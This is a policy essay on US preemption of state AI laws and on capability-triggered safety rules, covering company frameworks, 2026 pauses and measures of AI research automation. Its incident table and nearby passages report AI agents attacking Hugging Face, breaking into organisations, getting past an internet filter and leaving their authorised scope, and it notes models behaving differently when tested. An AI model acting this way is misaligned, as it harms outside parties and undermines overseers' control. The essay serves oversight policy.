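Congress can override state laws (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. That July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. None of these steps is an act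 of Congress, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI framework in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

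Seven weeks later the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would bar states from adding duties for these developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November Trahan proposed a new version that would let states keep stricter rules and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If passed, it would be a rare law aimed directly at the automation of AI research.

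Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take over in January, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

### Speed as an argument for and against rules

In his executive order, Trump presents AI as a race against foreign adversaries and argues that state rules would slow American companies down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly in taxes from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

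Fiefia draws the opposite conclusion from the pace of progress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he criticised the proposed three-year override in December, telling a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In three years the time horizon would grow 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, or about a thousandfold if every 3.6 months. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against such a freeze.

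CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the same panel that conflicting state rules especially burden small companies. This is a good argument for one national standard, but a weak one for barring state rules before Congress has written an adequate replacement. If a new danger appeared during the three years, states could not respond on the topics covered by the override, and Congress would have to pass another law. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a federal agency update the standard, as the Commission can update the EU's compute threshold.

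## Rules triggered by what AI can do

Lawmakers can avoid some of this delay by writing a rule in advance that takes effect when AI's measured capabilities reach a set level. They can then do the slow work of drafting and negotiating before the danger appears, without having to predict when it will.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such promises "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain ability, the developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would first have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help.

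AI companies made the first of these commitments themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote frameworks. By December 2024, sixteen companies had announced similar plans. Karnofsky complains that the companies barely explained how they had chosen their trigger levels.

A trigger needs four things to work: an ability that someone can measure, a level that leaves a margin before the ability becomes dangerous, a measurer who is independent of the company, and a consequence that nobody can drop when it becomes inconvenient.

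### How wide the margin must be

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches a work-month, or 167 hours. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and a regulator tests the best models every six months. Between two tests the horizon can grow by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

A model could therefore fall just short of the trigger at one test, and its successor could have a horizon 3.2 times as long by the next. Catching that successor in time requires a trigger no higher than 167/3.2, or about 53 hours. If companies then need two months to put safeguards in place, the trigger has to allow for eight months of growth, which lowers it to 36 hours.

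| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe trigger | Highest safe trigger if safeguards take two months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 10 times | 17 h | 11 h |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 53 h | 36 h |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 94 h | 64 h |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 138 h | 94 h |

The work-month is only an example of a dangerous level, but the best models of September 2026 could already complete tasks of about 40 hours, which is less than a quarter of that level. A regulator who tested twice a year and allowed two months for safeguards would have had to act by then.

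Measurement error widens the margin further. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval that reached 66 hours. Allowing for an error that large would mean lowering the 53-hour trigger to about 10 hours. Companies would then often have to protect models that can't yet do the harm in question.

Ability also rises in jumps, when a company finishes a new model, so testing each model before staff start using it makes more sense than testing on fixed dates. For each trigger, Karnofsky suggests designing a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, evaluators might have a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as building the weapon. These tests are slow and expensive, but evaluators could rely on cheaper ones for as long as failing them is strong evidence that a model would fail the limit eval.

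### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI research automation. AI for Less Suffering, a website that reproduces the company's update notes, gives the wording as AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that people could read this as doubling researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress. Doubling the rate of progress is harder, and Cotra roughly estimates that it would take a productivity uplift of about ten times.

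Even the clarified wording leaves open what to compare. METR's central estimates for October 2026 were that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then have been about 1.2. Epoch AI separately estimates that its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Together these figures give three answers:

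| Comparison | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Pace in October 2026 against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Pace in October 2026 against the estimated pace without AI | 1.6 |
| Pace in October 2026 against the pace before April 2024 | 3.6 |

The last row is closest to the 2018–2024 baseline in the wording, but it includes a speed-up that had little to do with AI doing research. Anthropic uses the comparison in the middle row. According to the investment site Webull, the company said in its August risk report that its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

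Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the report, likewise notes that the company kept its "low" risk rating with less conviction. Once tests have saturated, a company can no longer use them to tell how close it is to the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic and its outside reviewers differed on whether its models had crossed the threshold. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic said its current models had not reached it but warned that future ones might soon. Three days later, METR called it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. Cotra went further in a post that Zvi quotes, writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared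 to have been crossed.

Anthropic did not accept or reject her reading that day. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

I think Cotra's reading is defensible but not established, because METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3. A better definition would not remove that uncertainty, but a rule could deal with it by saying who has to prove what. If the trigger applied whenever an evaluator found it plausible that a model had crossed the threshold, METR's finding would have been enough. If it required proof, Anthropic could probably have continued for months.

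### Who measures, and what follows

METR's reviews have become more thorough. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report drew heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. By the autumn, METR had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data.

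The terms still favoured the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. It redacted much more in the November assessment. METR reached its own conclusions, but it took part by invitation, and a company that expected an unwelcome answer could choose not to invite anyone.

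The weakest part of Anthropic's trigger is what the company has to do once it is met. Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Some commitments still apply whatever competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that a model that crosses the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons must have at least "ASL-3" protections, which include access controls and software that blocks dangerous requests. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list that it calls "ambitious but achievable". According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have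 made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. These measures are useful, but none would require Anthropic to slow its research, even if everyone agreed with Cotra.

The change is defensible, because a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one, and a modest promise that it will keep is worth more than a strict one that it would break. Still, a company can rewrite its own voluntary rules, and this was not the first promise that Anthropic had weakened before it came due. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had reached the third level without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the commitment, and that its current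 policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's framework has covered self-improvement from the start. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the 2023 version, which warned that a "concentrated burst of capability gains" could exceed people's ability to anticipate and react.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for the risk of AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. This is why the company later asked 28 researchers to choose between such an engineer and its newest internal model. A model is "Critical" if it can do research better than the best scientists, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace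 for several months.

A fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's twofold one. If OpenAI were progressing as fast as METR estimates that Anthropic is, it would still be far below "Critical". But the consequence is stronger, because the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The text also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk. OpenAI makes all these judgements itself. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

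The framework has had one serious test, on cyberattacks. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September and began releasing the model, with safeguards, two days later. The trigger worked in that OpenAI acted on suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But within four weeks the same company decided both that the danger had arrived and that its own safeguards were good enough.

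### What made companies stop in 2026

The interruptions of 2026 followed incidents or worrying behaviour, except for the interruption to work on Astra. The table draws on statements by OpenAI and Anthropic and on reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason or occasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
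| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot |
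| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |

The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so at least part of that pause had ended within eight weeks.

These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work within days. They did little to slow AI down, though that mostly wasn't their purpose. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume and on what evidence. Incidents will probably remain a useful trigger because they are hard to dispute, but they prompt action only after something has gone wrong.

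### Proposals for a common pace

A company gives up less by pausing if its competitors pause too. In June, Anthropic argued for keeping the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

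The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier, Reuters reported. Embedded evaluators would make measurements more independent, but neither they nor a general wish to coordinate determines what happens when a measurement is too high, whereas a law could specify the consequence in advance.

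Coordinating on speed also requires a way to measure it. The newsletter thezvi reports that in November OpenAI published how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed it as a pacing measure. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity shows how uncertain its predictions are:

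perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens)

If a model assigns probabilities of 50% and 12.5% to two correct tokens, the geometric mean is 25% and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as assigning equal probability to four possible tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark because it needs no human graders or task times and doesn't saturate the way a pass-or-fail test does. But it depends on how the software divides text into tokens. If one company splits the same text into twice as many tokens, and its model gives the whole text the same probability, perplexity falls from 4 to 2 even though the model is no better. Evaluators could fix this by calculating uncertainty per character and using the same secret text for every company.

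A deeper problem is that perplexity leaves out gains made after pretraining, which account for much of the recent progress in coding. These gains come from reinforcement learning, better harnesses and longer computing times. A company could therefore keep its model's perplexity within an agreed limit and still improve its coding agents quickly.

Governments could instead limit the computing power that companies spend on experiments. In Cotra's simple model, research output grows with the square root of the product of researchers' work and experimental compute. If agents quadrupled the work, companies would have to cut experimental compute to a quarter to keep output constant. If work counted for twice as much as experimental compute, they would have to cut it to a sixteenth. Since nobody knows the right weighting, a regulator would have to set a limit, watch progress and adjust the limit.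 It would also have to cover the computing power that runs the agents, or companies could shift spending from experiments to more agents.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

A trigger could also depend on how much AI research is automated and whether people can still check it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, some of which companies could calculate from existing records. They are particularly concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI-driven research needs and how much it gets.

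One of the simpler measures is the share of research spending that goes on computing power instead of people. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a share of 80%. If agents take over work and staff costs fall to $1 billion, the share rises to 89%. It would rise just as much if the price of chips doubled, so a higher share alone is weak evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures. A rising share is better evidence of automation if researchers also report spending less time on experiments and more on checking AI's work.

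Other measures concern control more directly. Companies could list the actions that AI may take without a person's approval, count attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and record how often AI-written work is defective at each level of review. They could also instruct a model to sabotage an experiment in a safe copy of their systems and see whether their monitoring catches it.

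Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's scale of AI autonomy, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. The 26% of work that Claude leads is at AL4, and no measured area had reached AL5 by August. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000, while people reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

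These figures could support a trigger that doesn't require guessing at what point AI becomes dangerous. For instance, if defects in AI-written research code rose while the share that people reviewed fell, a company would have to stop handing more work to AI until its review caught up. Such a rule would slow research only where oversight had fallen behind, and would allow faster research if AI also improved the checking. However, it would miss a dangerous ability that emerged while oversight looked adequate, so it could supplement a capability test but not replace one.

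### Gaming, secrecy and rivals

AI companies usually want their models to score well, but they have a reason to want low scores if high ones trigger costly rules. A company could test a model with a poor harness, allow it too few tokens or report only the results that suit it. Chan and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, which can also distort results. Evaluators can reduce these problems by choosing the harness themselves, keeping tasks secret and comparing the results with what the company's own staff use the model for. Spending on agents is harder to hide than a test result, because suppliers and accountants have records of it. If a model scored badly while its developer spent heavily on using it for research, an evaluator would have good reason to re-examine the score.

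Secrecy is harder to dismiss as an excuse because, as McCandlish points out, the details could help competitors. But a reviewer needs those details. METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more information, so a reviewer with less access could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. An evaluator could examine everything in confidence and publish only whether the company had crossed the threshold and how certain the finding was. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry. Zvi wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report. Either proposal would give the evidence to a government body that the company can't refuse.

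Competition is the strongest objection to making a halt automatic. A national law can bind every company in one country, which addresses the worry that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge. But it can't bind developers abroad, who could catch up during a long halt. To keep its lead, a country would need an agreement with its rivals and a way to check that they were complying.

Many consequences other than a halt would reduce a country's lead little or not at all. If crossing a threshold required a company to protect its model's weights better, rivals would find it harder to steal them. Monitoring agents more closely and reporting new abilities to the government would take some staff and computing power, but research could continue. A government could attach these duties to a trigger now, without waiting for other countries, and keep the halt for a higher threshold that it negotiates with them.
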